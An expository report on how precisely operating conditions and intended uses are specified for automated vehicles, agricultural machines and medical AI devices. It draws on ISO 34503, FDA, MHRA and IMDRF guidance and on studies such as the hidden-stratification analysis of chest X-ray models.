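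ASAM avoids this by measuring completeness against a fixed taxonomy. No taxonomy can include everything, but a developer can place every attribute in a given taxonomy either inside or outside the ODD. How to interpret an ODD's silence is then a question only for attributes that the taxonomy names. If it doesn't name wet leaves, the developer can't use them as an excuse, but nobody has been prompted to test for them either.

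Software can force people to describe operating conditions explicitly. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote ISO's taxonomy as a template in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. The template rejects impossible or forbidden values, such as a lane width outside the range of 2.7 to 3.2 metres. It has no default for whether traffic drives on the left or the right, so whoever fills it in has to choose.

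Skoglund and colleagues call their ODD restrictive because it includes only what somebody specifies. But lane width defaults to 2.7 metres, so an author who never thinks about lanes still gets that value. An omission can therefore have a third meaning, that the usual value applies, and a reader of the finished file can't tell whether anyone chose it.

### Green tractors under 200 kilowatts

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) combines the restrictive and permissive readings. A farm machine's work changes the place where it operates. A cultivator crossing a field of stubble leaves cultivated soil behind it, and a cutter bar might shorten a crop from 70 to 20 centimetres. The paper therefore adds a category for such processes and describes each one by a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition.

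Under their rules, an ODD excludes any attribute it doesn't mention. If it mentions an attribute, it includes everything below that attribute in the hierarchy unless the writer narrows it down.

To narrow it down, the writer moves to a higher *level of detail*, an idea that Felske and colleagues borrow from a standard for three-dimensional city models. Their example is a tractor:

| What the ODD mentions | Which tractors it includes |
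|---|---|
| Nothing about tractors | None |
| "Tractors" | All tractors of any shape, size or colour |
| "Green tractors" | Green tractors of any shape or size |
| "Green tractors under 200 kW" | Green tractors below that power, whatever their shape |
| "Tractor X" | One particular model |

A purely restrictive approach would require a list of every acceptable tractor, which Felske and colleagues consider impractical. Under the combined rule, a writer adds only the details that affect the machine's safety, so the ODD needn't mention colour if it makes no difference.

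They also work through an invented example, a driverless tractor that cultivates fields. The initial description allows it to work at any hour, anywhere in Europe, on any soil, with stubble up to 15 centimetres high, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling. It must detect people but need not detect other objects. They look for gaps by writing short scenarios and checking whether each one falls inside the description.

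A field in the foothills of the Austrian Alps fits the description, but slopes of 10 per cent or more would make it harder to guarantee safety, so they add a limit on slope. A snow-covered field also fits, because the description rules out falling snow but not snow on the ground, so they exclude that too. After two more scenarios, a foggy field in Denmark and a man sitting on an old well in Poland, they conclude that collecting data on all the environmental conditions in Europe would be too complex, and they reduce the area to Germany.

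The rule for what a description leaves unsaid gave a clear answer in all these cases, but some of the answers were wrong. People noticed only because somebody thought of the Alps and realized that "fields in Europe" included every slope in Europe.

Excluding a condition from the ODD doesn't prevent it from occurring. In a third scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. The imagined software might mistake anyone over two metres for a tree, so Felske and colleagues exclude such people from the ODD. The description is now accurate, but tall people can still walk into fields, and the tractor can't respond by stopping because it would first have to recognise them as people. The exclusion protects them only if a fence, a farmer or another sensor enforces it.

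### Operating conditions as a set

Shakeri, who works at the German Aerospace Center, uses set theory to make these ideas exact. Suppose that only two attributes matter. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians are either present or not. That gives six possible combinations, and together they make up the operational domain. More generally, if there are *n* attributes and the possible values of each form the sets D₁ to Dₙ, then

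*OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.*

Each member of this set is a *tuple*, a list with one value for each attribute, such as (motorway, no pedestrians). The ODD is the subset of the operational domain containing the tuples that satisfy a specification, which is a list of statements that must all be true. Only one of the six tuples satisfies both "the road type is motorway" and "no pedestrians are present".

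Adding speed as a third attribute makes the number of tuples infinite, because speed can take any value, but the specification needs only one more statement. To monitor the ODD, the vehicle measures each attribute and checks whether the resulting tuple satisfies every statement.

Translating plain language into formal statements can reveal ambiguities. Shakeri's example allows the vehicle to drive "up to speed of 60 km/h", but the formal version requires a speed of *less than* 60, which rules out driving at exactly 60. The difference hardly matters on a road, but a similar slip about a patient's age or a drug dose could matter.

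In these terms, breadth is how much of the operational domain the ODD covers, and granularity is how many different tuples the attributes can form. Each new attribute multiplies that number, along with the work of testing. Vagueness remains because someone has to decide which tuple describes the real situation, even though every tuple either satisfies the specification or doesn't. For example, it may be unclear whether a pedestrian with one foot on the kerb is present on the road. Shakeri leaves open whether to treat an object as a point or give it a radius, and how to allow for measurement error.

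Based on the formal definition, Shakeri objects to the standards committees' phrase "ODD taxonomy". An ODD belongs to a particular vehicle and changes whenever engineers change its sensors or design. The hierarchies in ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 describe features of the world that exist regardless of what a vehicle can do, so Shakeri calls them taxonomies of the *operational domain*. The distinction is partly about naming, but it is useful. Two manufacturers can use the same taxonomy to describe very different ODDs, which lets a buyer compare them. Adding attributes to the taxonomy doesn't in itself make any manufacturer's ODD more detailed.

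Shakeri also notes that there is no single correct set of attributes. Some standards might include the type of asphalt, because it affects how a vehicle handles, while others might leave it out as too detailed.

### Why the lists stay incomplete

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik listed factors they had found to matter when examining autonomous vehicles. The list covers operating conditions, the objects and events a vehicle must detect, its manoeuvres and how it handles faults. They hoped it would grow into a public master list, so that nobody would overlook a problem that others already knew about, but they thought any such list "unlikely to be complete".

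We can't tell from their admission how many conditions are missing or how dangerous they are, but the people who write the standards agree with it. PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 both let users add attributes. ISO also accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it wants vehicles to have a safe way of responding when they leave their ODD.

A master list can help with conditions someone has already met, but not with those nobody has thought of. It can also fail when every condition is on the list but the danger comes from how they combine.

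### Relations between objects

Image-recognition software sometimes recognises people in front of buildings but not in front of a park. A list of operating conditions can include both "pedestrians" and "parks" without covering pedestrians who stand in front of trees. An *ontology* is a formal model of the things in an environment, their properties and the relations between them, so it can describe such situations.

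Many ontologies for driving organise a scene into six layers, following a model from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. The layers are the road, the infrastructure along it, temporary changes such as road works, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Felske and colleagues add a seventh layer for farm work that permanently changes the other layers.

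Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024), in *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, argue that the six-layer model sorts objects by function and movement but leaves out their appearance and their relation to the surrounding scene, which matter most for a camera system. They propose seven "granularity orders", which run from the whole setting down to marks on a surface.

| Order | What it describes | Example |
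|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | A city |
| +2 | Scene | A city park |
| +1 | Group of similar objects | Trees and bushes |
| 0 | Single object | A pedestrian |
| −1 | The side that the camera sees | The pedestrian's front |
| −2 | Component | A hand |
| −3 | Pattern or lettering on a surface | A print on a T-shirt |

A tester uses these orders to draw a graph that connects each object to the scene around it and to its own parts. The tester marks whether the software recognised the object, misclassified it, missed it or detected something that wasn't there. If the software recognises a scooter downtown but misclassifies it in a park, the graph shows that the background may be the cause.

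Padusinski and colleagues tried this on three scenarios with existing recognition models. One scenario was meant to test whether a driving system would recognise a person crossing the road, but the test kept failing because the software mistook a "30" painted on the road for a car and the vehicle stopped. Someone who recorded only the failure would have wrongly concluded that the system could not recognise the pedestrian.

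In another case, the software classified a stop sign printed on a T-shirt and a protest placard reading "Stop Climate Change" as traffic signs. In a third, a model had been trained on laser scans of Karlsruhe, where pedestrian zones, trees and buildings line most of the recorded streets. When tested beside a flat meadow in the same city, it labelled the road more than five metres ahead as vegetation.

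A typical ODD such as "urban roads, dry, in daylight" wouldn't distinguish any of these failures from ordinary driving. But the team labelled the scenes by hand and deliberately included unfamiliar objects, so the results show that such details can matter but not how often. Describing every scene down to the lettering on T-shirts would take a huge amount of work, and Padusinski and colleagues say the method needs automatic labelling to be practical. It may make more sense to include this much detail only in the description for the recognition software, and not in the ODD of the whole car. European aviation guidance takes a similar approach, with a more detailed description for the machine-learning component than for the system around it.

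### How often each condition occurs

A description can specify exactly which situations are inside the ODD and still not be enough to calculate a rate of harm, because the rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with software that tells cats from dogs. Suppose it classifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs correctly. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, since the description "cats and dogs" doesn't specify how many of each to use. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the software would be right about 90.7 per cent of the time.

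The same is true of a safety claim of the form P(H | C) < r. If we divide the conditions C into cells, such as "night, rain and motorway", then

*P(H | C) = the sum, over all cells k, of P(k | C) × P(H | k).*

P(H | k) is the rate of harm in cell k, and P(k | C) is the share of use that falls in that cell. Unless the rate of harm is the same in every cell, a developer can lower the measured overall rate just by testing more in the cells where harm is rarer. So a claim about an average rate of harm needs to specify how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are allowed.

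Wiesbrock, whose company specialises in testing, proposes adding these frequencies to an ontology and illustrates the method with automated trains. The ontology divides situations into classes, for example by the type of line, the length and curvature of each section of track, and the signals beside it. Each class then gets a probability.

The modeller specifies how often each value occurs by itself and describes the important dependencies, because there are too many combinations to estimate each one's probability separately. For instance, high-speed lines have no tight curves, and summer is usually warmer than winter. An algorithm then assigns the combinations probabilities consistent with this information. Testers can use these probabilities to draw random cases or to reweight tests they have already run.

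Wiesbrock also suggests dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. If the software recognises black and yellow dogs equally well, there is no need to separate them by colour.

This is one of the few explicit rules for when to stop refining a description, and it depends on what affects the system, not on which distinctions people find natural. But to apply it, one has to know how failures are distributed, which is what one runs the tests to learn. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can carry out the refinement systematically with realistic resources, and recommends modelling as finely as possible because a rough statistical model is better than none. That advice is less helpful for someone with a limited budget. The probabilities can also be wrong, since they may come from one region or one year, and a railway that opens a new mountain line will have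 a different mix of curves and weather.

### What engineers say about writing an ODD

The interview study by Heyn and colleagues gives some idea of how people write ODDs in practice. It centred on a company that supplies sensor systems to car makers. Seven of the 13 participants worked at two such suppliers in Sweden and the United States, and four worked at car makers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. Each interview took about an hour. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, asked four of the participants to vote on them, and reported only the themes that won a majority.

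All the interviewees accepted SAE's definition of an ODD, but most thought it incomplete. They wanted the ODD to include the state of the vehicle and its sensors, and the behaviour of the driver, who might be distracted or drunk. Ten of them wanted it to mention road and lane conditions explicitly. Most also wanted a description of the zone beyond the ODD where the system works less well but is still safe.

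The interviewees didn't agree on how to produce an operational design domain (ODD). One started with what the system was supposed to do, explored where it would do it, and derived the ODD from that. Another started with a draft ODD, chose a few uses that fitted it, and gradually widened the ODD as the team learned what the system could do.

Most worryingly, the interviewees said that people often don't label their assumptions as such. Engineers often have to assume something about the conditions in which a system will work, for example that some measured quantity changes linearly. Without a label, a colleague who reads the document later can't tell an assumption from an established fact. This is especially a problem for rare situations, which require many assumptions.

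The interviewees also knew of no accepted method for showing that an ODD was complete, so developers tend to start with a very narrow ODD and expand it in small steps. This can lead to long development times or overly cautious systems. Too little knowledge about the conditions can therefore make a scope statement too narrow as well as too broad.

The study reports the views of 13 people in one industry, and three votes were enough to confirm a theme. It also appeared before ISO published ISO 34503, which addresses some of the complaints by providing the common vocabulary the interviewees wanted and covering conditions inside the vehicle in an annex. But a developer can fill in every attribute in the standard's taxonomy without recording which values were measured and which were guessed.

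Even with a common vocabulary, engineers need different descriptions of operating conditions for different tasks. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed standards and industry reports to find out what engineers need from an ODD, then matched those needs with methods from the research literature. The researchers concluded that the needs differed too much between tasks for one description to serve them all.

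If so, a company may need several versions of the same ODD, perhaps a short one for the driver, one with measurable limits for the monitoring software and one with frequencies for the testers. It would then have to keep them consistent. Hillen and colleagues found that methods for managing changes to an ODD are needed but lacking. If engineers replace a camera and the new one doesn't work properly in rain above 2 mm per hour, they have to change the limit in every version and work out which of the old test results are still valid.

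## How specific must the intended use of a medical AI device be?

The scope statement for a medical device starts from the device's purpose, and the question of how specific that purpose must be is older than nearly all medical AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices may be sold. Its *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) ranks statements of purpose by how specific they are. The FDA still lists the document as final guidance, although it binds neither the agency nor the public.

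The guidance deals with a fairly narrow legal question, which is whether a specific use of a device falls within an existing general use or is a new intended use. Many devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. If the predicate is sold for a general use and the new device is for a specific use within it, the maker can still use the 510(k) route. If the specific use amounts to a new intended use, the maker usually has to apply for premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use. A Senate committee complained in 1997 that the FDA had shown no consistent pattern in these decisions, and Congress told the agency to explain how it makes them.

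### Four levels for diagnosis, five for treatment

The FDA ranks statements about diagnostic devices on four levels. The last column below applies them to the chest X-ray tool.

| Level | What the statement identifies | FDA's examples | Possible wording for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physical or biochemical measurement | An image, a heart rate | "Displays chest X-rays" |
| 2 | A group of patients or a part of the body | Women, children of certain ages, the brain | "Displays chest X-rays of adults" |
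| 3 | The clinical use of the measurement | Diagnosis, screening | "Flags suspected pneumothorax in adults, so that a doctor reads those images first" |
| 4 | An effect on what happens to patients | Screening mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer | "Reduces deaths from pneumothorax" |

Statements of intended use for devices that treat or prevent disease have five levels of specificity. The least specific names only a function, such as cutting. The second names a type of tissue, such as soft tissue, and the third names an organ or organ system, such as the liver. The fourth names a disease or a group of patients, for example the removal of tumours that have spread to the liver. At the fifth level, the maker promises a result, such as more lasting remissions when doctors use the device alongside chemotherapy.

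The diagnostic levels differ in what they describe, not only in how much detail they give. In the general form of a safety claim, *P(H | C) < r*, moving from level 1 to level 2 changes the conditions C, while moving to level 3 or 4 also changes H, the event that counts as a failure. A tool that only displays X-rays fails if it shows the wrong picture. A tool that flags pneumothorax fails if a patient with a collapsed lung is left at the back of the queue. A tool claimed to reduce deaths could find every collapsed lung and still fail, for instance because the hospital has nobody free at night to act on the flags.

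### Tendons and tumours

Two of the FDA's worked examples start from the same device, an ultrasound scanner on sale for "evaluation of soft tissue".

In one case, the maker wanted to add a claim that the scanner can distinguish small soft-tissue parts such as tendons and nerves. The FDA held that the claim fell within the general use because it added no significant risk and only described the anatomical detail doctors could see with improved technology.

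In the other case, the maker wanted to claim that the scanner helps tell benign from malignant breast lesions. The FDA held that this use was not substantially equivalent to the general use. If a doctor wrongly concludes that a lump is harmless, the patient may postpone a biopsy, and the agency considered that risk far greater than the risk from a false negative in general ultrasound. Breast cancer is also common and serious, so a change in how doctors manage suspicious lumps could affect many women.

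Both new statements are more specific than "evaluation of soft tissue", but only the one about breast lesions covers a medical decision. Suppose 1,000 women with a suspicious lump have a scan, and 100 of them have cancer. If the scanner produces a clear picture of every lump, it meets the general statement, even if doctors misread some of the pictures. But if the maker promises that the scanner will separate benign lumps from malignant ones, and eight of the cancers look benign, the scanner has failed to do what the maker promised in those eight cases.

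So a more specific statement can be a stronger claim, even though restricting a claim to fewer cases usually weakens it. The breast-lesion statement covers fewer scans than the soft-tissue one, but it rules out more results for each scan, and the maker needs different evidence to support it.

A more specific statement of intended use can cover more patients than a general one. A laboratory test for factor VII, a protein that helps blood to clot, was sold for people with a known or suspected deficiency, which is a rare genetic disorder. A proposed new use was predicting strokes. This seems like one particular application of the same measurement, but it would have meant testing large numbers of adults without symptoms. The FDA refused to treat it as part of the general use, partly because a positive result could lead to invasive follow-up tests, and partly because the published literature hardly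 described this use.

A test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, had the general use of identifying the infection in ulcer patients. The specific use was identifying it in children with ulcers. The FDA saw no evidence that the risks differed much between the two uses, and doctors already knew a lot about using the test at different ages. The specific use narrowed the group of patients but didn't change the test's purpose, so it fell within the general use.

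### Seven criteria and no formula

The FDA lists seven things that its reviewers weigh:

1. *Risk.* Does the specific use bring risks that the general use does not?
2. *Public health impact.* Does it affect public health much more, for example by reaching a different population?
3. *Knowledge base.* Does existing evidence show that doctors already regard it as part of the general use?
4. *Endpoints.* Can the measures of success for the general use also serve for the specific one?
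5. *Tool or treatment.* Does the device help a doctor to perform a task, or is it the treatment itself?
6. *Adjunctive therapy.* Does the specific use need another product that the general use does not?
7. *Design changes.* Has the maker altered the device in a way that makes it less suitable for its other uses?

For lasers, the FDA accepted "wrinkle removal" as part of "skin resurfacing" because success means much the same thing in both. It did not accept reshaping the cornea to correct short sight as part of cutting and coagulating soft tissue. The endpoint for reshaping the cornea is how well the patient can see, which nobody can work out from how cleanly a laser cuts.

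Suction devices illustrate the difference between a tool and a treatment. Surgeons had long used them to clear tissue and fluid during operations. When makers proposed using them to remove fat and reshape the body, suction became the treatment itself, to be performed on many healthy people. The FDA required premarket approval for this use.

The criteria can also support a larger claim. Condoms were sold to prevent sexually transmitted diseases in general, and makers wanted to name HIV. The FDA ordinarily treats a statement that names a particular disease as outside the general use, but it allowed the 510(k) route here because condoms had an established safety record and worked in the same way against HIV, and because the possible public health benefit outweighed concerns about limited effectiveness data.

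The FDA says it offers no "bright line rule" for deciding whether a specific use falls within a general one. A statement's level of specificity doesn't decide this either. On the list for treatments, naming a disease and naming a group of patients are both at the fourth level, yet a narrower group usually stays within the general use and a particular disease usually does not. Five of the nine worked examples ended in refusal, but a maker can't estimate its chances from them, because the agency picked them to show difficult cases and says it clears the vast majority of such requests.

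This flexibility makes the guidance hard to use for prediction, but the reviewers seem right to ask what can go wrong and what evidence exists, rather than how many adjectives a statement contains.

### A brochure can widen the scope

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use for which it is intended according to the manufacturer's own material, including the label, instructions, promotional and sales material, and clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's file of clinical evidence). The legal scope of use therefore depends on more than the sentence headed "intended use", whereas in driving the developer's ODD document is the scope statement.

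The British definition also covers labels, instructions and promotional material. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, adds in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) that people should read all this as an objective observer would. American law refers to the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, evidence of that intent can include what they say and how they design and distribute the product.

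So if the X-ray tool's label reads "for flagging suspected pneumothorax, not for ruling it out" but the maker promises in its sales brochure that doctors can stop worrying about unflagged images, the maker may have claimed that the tool can also rule out pneumothorax. An outsider has to read both the label and the brochure to know whether a case was within the intended use.

### What the British and international rules ask for

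The MHRA wants an intended purpose to cover four elements: what the software does, the patients, the users and the setting. Makers must describe the software's inputs and outputs and what the user should do with the outputs. They must also specify the users' training and both the building and the computer systems in which the software will run.

If a maker doesn't fully specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the population is "the largest it could be". A maker who doesn't rule out pregnant women, for example, has included them. This is the permissive reading from the driving standards, and the MHRA backs it by requiring evidence that the product is safe and effective across the whole population, so a maker who leaves out a restriction has more to prove. As with the driving taxonomies, though, the rule works only for attributes that somebody thinks to ask about.

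The MHRA leaves the level of detail to the maker, but advises that when in doubt, being more specific is usually simpler and safer. Its rule of thumb is to ask whether the intended use statement describes performance that someone could test. If no clinical trial could show that the device performs as described, the statement is probably unsuitable. This comes close to requiring a falsifiable claim, because without one makers can't collect the evidence the law demands.

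A statement of intended use can break this rule even when each of its parts is clear. In one of the agency's examples, a product takes in electronic health records and has separate modules for predicting sepsis and for predicting cardiac arrest. Each module has a definite purpose, but the maker sells them together as a product for sorting patients by urgency. The maker then needs evidence for every module, and a single trial covering them all is hard to design. Software also tends to gain functions through updates, until the original statement no longer describes it.

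The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to agree on common approaches, published a similar list in January 2025. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) names seven elements: the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, and the software's function, including how its inputs and outputs fit into clinical work. It advises makers to avoid "excessively general and/or open-ended language". It also treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ. But the document is not a regulation, and IMDRF says not to treat it as a checklist.

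Neither list includes a numerical value like ISO's 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour. The regulators name the kinds of conditions a maker should consider and leave the values to the maker and the reviewer. This may be unavoidable when the same rules have to cover both eye scanners and sepsis alarms.

### Rewriting one sentence about diabetic eyes

The MHRA gives the example of an invented product that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In a first attempt at stating the intended use, the maker describes the product as being for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" and for alerting users when to refer patients for treatment.

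The agency calls this vague. In the terms used here, "patients with diabetes" is mostly broad and coarse rather than vague, since a doctor can usually tell who has diabetes. It is too broad because the developer trained the software only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, and nobody had shown that it worked for anyone else. The statement also doesn't specify whether the user is an optometrist deciding whom to refer or a hospital specialist deciding on treatment, and evidence for one use may not apply to the other.

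The rewritten statement restricts the product to trained optometrists checking for stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. It specifies a make of scanner and two versions of its operating system. It also sets a minimum sensitivity of 97 per cent, meaning the software detects at least 97 of every 100 people with the condition, and a minimum specificity of 88 per cent, meaning it correctly clears at least 88 of every 100 people without it.

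This is an unusually complete scope statement, with a rate of failure built in. It still leaves out prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, and that makes a large difference to what a flag means. Take two clinics that each test 1,000 people who fit the description:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 (20 per cent) | 20 (2 per cent) |
| Correct flags | 194 | about 19 |
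| False alarms | 96 | about 118 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67 per cent | 14 per cent |

The software performs exactly as promised in both clinics, but a third of its flags are false alarms in clinic A and about six out of seven are in clinic B. A specialist who receives clinic B's referrals may soon stop taking them seriously. Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs shows the same problem.

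In another of the agency's invented cases, the data don't match the intended use. A maker wants general practitioners to use ultrasound software to look for gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. The statement is clear enough, but the data came from one centre of excellence, where specialist radiographers used a single type of ultrasound system. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and more than 80 per cent were women. The maker has to run a study with general practitioners and change the age range to 45 to 75, and authorization comes two years late. It then plans a further study to add younger adults.

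The new range drops people under 45 but adds people from 70 to 75, because the limits now match the evidence. The MHRA doesn't explain how the maker resolved the shortage of men or the reliance on a single type of scanner, and either could matter as much as age.

### Two devices on the American market

Real indications are shorter than the MHRA's model. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Its indication allows health care providers to use it to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The indication also names a single camera, the Topcon NW400.

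HealthPNX does nearly the same job as the imaginary X-ray tool. The FDA cleared it in 2019 to help hospitals prioritize adult chest X-rays with features that suggest pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The indication excludes basing clinical decisions on the results alone or using them to rule out pneumothorax, but it doesn't name a make of X-ray machine.

Both indications name the finding to be detected and restrict use to adults. The indication for IDx-DR specifies the equipment but not the type of diabetes or the kind of clinic. The indication for HealthPNX doesn't specify the X-ray machine or whether the patient should be standing or in bed, so a hospital that relies on portable machines would have to check elsewhere in the documents whether its use is covered. Neither indication specifies how common the condition should be among the patients.

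The difference in equipment may reflect the devices' different clinical claims. If IDx-DR misses a case, no specialist looks at the photograph that day, whereas if HealthPNX misses one, a radiologist should still read the image later. Two devices are too few to establish a pattern, but this one would fit the FDA's reasoning about ultrasound, in which a larger clinical claim needs closer control.

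Buyers can also read more than the indication. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) says that labelling for AI devices may need to include not only the intended use but also input requirements, known limitations, the conditions and data used in testing, and performance in subgroups. If makers supplied all of this, a hospital could compare its own scanners and patients with the test data, even when the indication was coarse. But failures often appear in groups that neither the indication nor the rest of the labelling mentions.

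### Why makers choose general or specific wording

A maker has good reasons to keep the purpose general. A general statement lets it sell to more customers and may keep a new version on the 510(k) route. The scanner for "evaluation of soft tissue" can go on sale without a trial on breast cancer, and doctors may examine breasts with it anyway. The doctor then makes the medical judgement and bears some of the blame if it is wrong. The MHRA also recognises that a young company may keep the purpose broad because it does not yet know which use will succeed clinically or commercially.

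Makers also have reasons to claim a specific use, according to the FDA. A competitor may bring out a device with a specific claim and take customers from one without it. A technical change may make the device better suited to one use. Doctors may already use the device routinely for a specific purpose, in which case both they and the maker want that use on the label "for both liability and reimbursement purposes". The MHRA says a clear purpose also helps a company show value for money to health services and agree with distributors on what they may advertise.

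Evidence requirements also favour specific wording, at least about patients and equipment. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that developers must train AI on data reflecting the intended-use population and should validate it in that population. A maker therefore has to recruit patients from every group it adds to the statement. The British agency likewise treats insufficient detail as a reason to demand more evidence, and suggests starting with a specific purpose and widening it as results come in.

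Together, these incentives probably favour statements that are specific about C and modest about H. A maker saves money by limiting the ages and scanners covered, and avoids the heavier review by promising to "flag" or "prioritize" instead of to diagnose. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a modest promise may be the only true one. But a hospital buys a pneumothorax tool hoping that fewer patients will come to harm, and such a statement doesn't promise that.

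### Generative AI can leave its own scope

All these rules assume that a device's function is fixed and that only people can take it outside its intended use. Someone may run the X-ray tool on a child, but the tool won't start recommending antibiotics. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, might recommend them even if that is outside its intended use.

The FDA's briefing paper describes an app in which a user enters a herb and a drug, and the app summarises any interactions reported in the literature. The agency generally doesn't enforce its device rules against such software, because the risk is low. If a generative model writes the summary, the maker's stated purpose is unchanged, but unless the maker controls the model well enough, it could invent an interaction or suggest a different herb and drug as treatment. In another example, a product intended only to summarise a patient's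 visit gives medical advice by adding a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned.

This adds a second way for use to fall outside C. The share *p* of use inside the scope, in the formula *p × r + (1 − p)*, now depends on the software as well as on how people behave. A maker can reduce the problem with controls on the inputs and outputs, for instance by blocking any answer that names a treatment. Testing can't eliminate the problem, because users can type anything and small changes in phrasing can change the answer. The FDA considers it unreasonable to expect anyone to evaluate every conceivable input.

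It also means that describing a device's intended use in the same words as an older device's no longer secures 510(k) clearance, the easier route to market. Under 510(k), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA thinks a generative device would likely raise such questions even if its intended use matched that of an older, non-generative device.

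On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz explains that the paper assesses risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, from giving information without directing anyone, through directing an action and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Like the levels of 1998, this approach ranks devices by how much they take on, not by how many conditions the statement of intended use contains.

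The paper models evaluation before sale on the way doctors qualify. Developers would first test the device's knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour with reusable benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical settings, for example by running the device silently alongside real care. This may suit a device whose uses nobody can list in advance, since a medical licence doesn't list every patient a doctor may see either. But Lenz objects that makers need acceptance criteria before they can test anything. Those criteria depend on design requirements, which state what the device is supposed to do, and Lenz adds that the paper doesn't discuss how to write them when outputs vary.

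The law firm Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA doesn't settle which generative functions count as medical devices in the first place. The FDA also doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require. It asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the device is closely monitored afterwards. IMDRF's draft describes monitoring that might include logs of prompts and responses, and software that sorts prompts by risk and passes the worrying ones to a person. An outsider could at least use these logs to establish afterwards which uses fell outside the intended purpose.

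The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Formal rules are still some way off, even for AI that isn't generative. The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025 and had not finalized it by October 2026. MedTech Dive reported that for fiscal 2026 the agency put the guidance on a second-tier list of documents to finish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, and notes that the FDA's earlier policy on AI devices emerged through decisions on individual products. The FDA's decisions on the first requests for a broad generative AI indication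 may therefore largely determine how specific such an indication must be.

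## What goes wrong when the description is too coarse?

Even a carefully written intended-use statement can group very different patients together. "Adults with pneumothorax" covers both a man who has just walked into an emergency room short of breath and a woman on a ward whose doctors are already draining the air through a tube in her chest. A tool can do much worse on patients like him than on patients like her, and its average performance won't show the difference.

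*Hidden stratification* is poor performance on a subgroup that the labels or the scope statement don't distinguish. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The problem starts when a label on the training images, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", covers dissimilar cases. Training rewards every correct answer, so the model learns whatever works for the largest or easiest group. Testers then use the same labels to calculate one performance figure for all the images, in which the large group outweighs the small one. They can't calculate a separate figure for the small group because nobody labelled it.

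In medicine the small group is often the one that matters most, because serious disease tends to be less common than mild disease.

### Collapsed lungs with a tube in them

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a research model that reads images from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

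The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. In the test set, 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the others, apparently because the model had partly learned to look for the tube. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one with a drain is usually harmless, so the model was less accurate for the patients who most needed it.

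A more precise scope statement could have revealed this. Even the most detailed of the three statements for the imaginary X-ray tool doesn't mention drains. If it had included "in patients without a chest drain", testers would have had to remove four-fifths of their pneumothorax images and report an AUC of 0.77. Every radiologist knows what a chest drain is, so the distinction was easy to draw once somebody thought of it.

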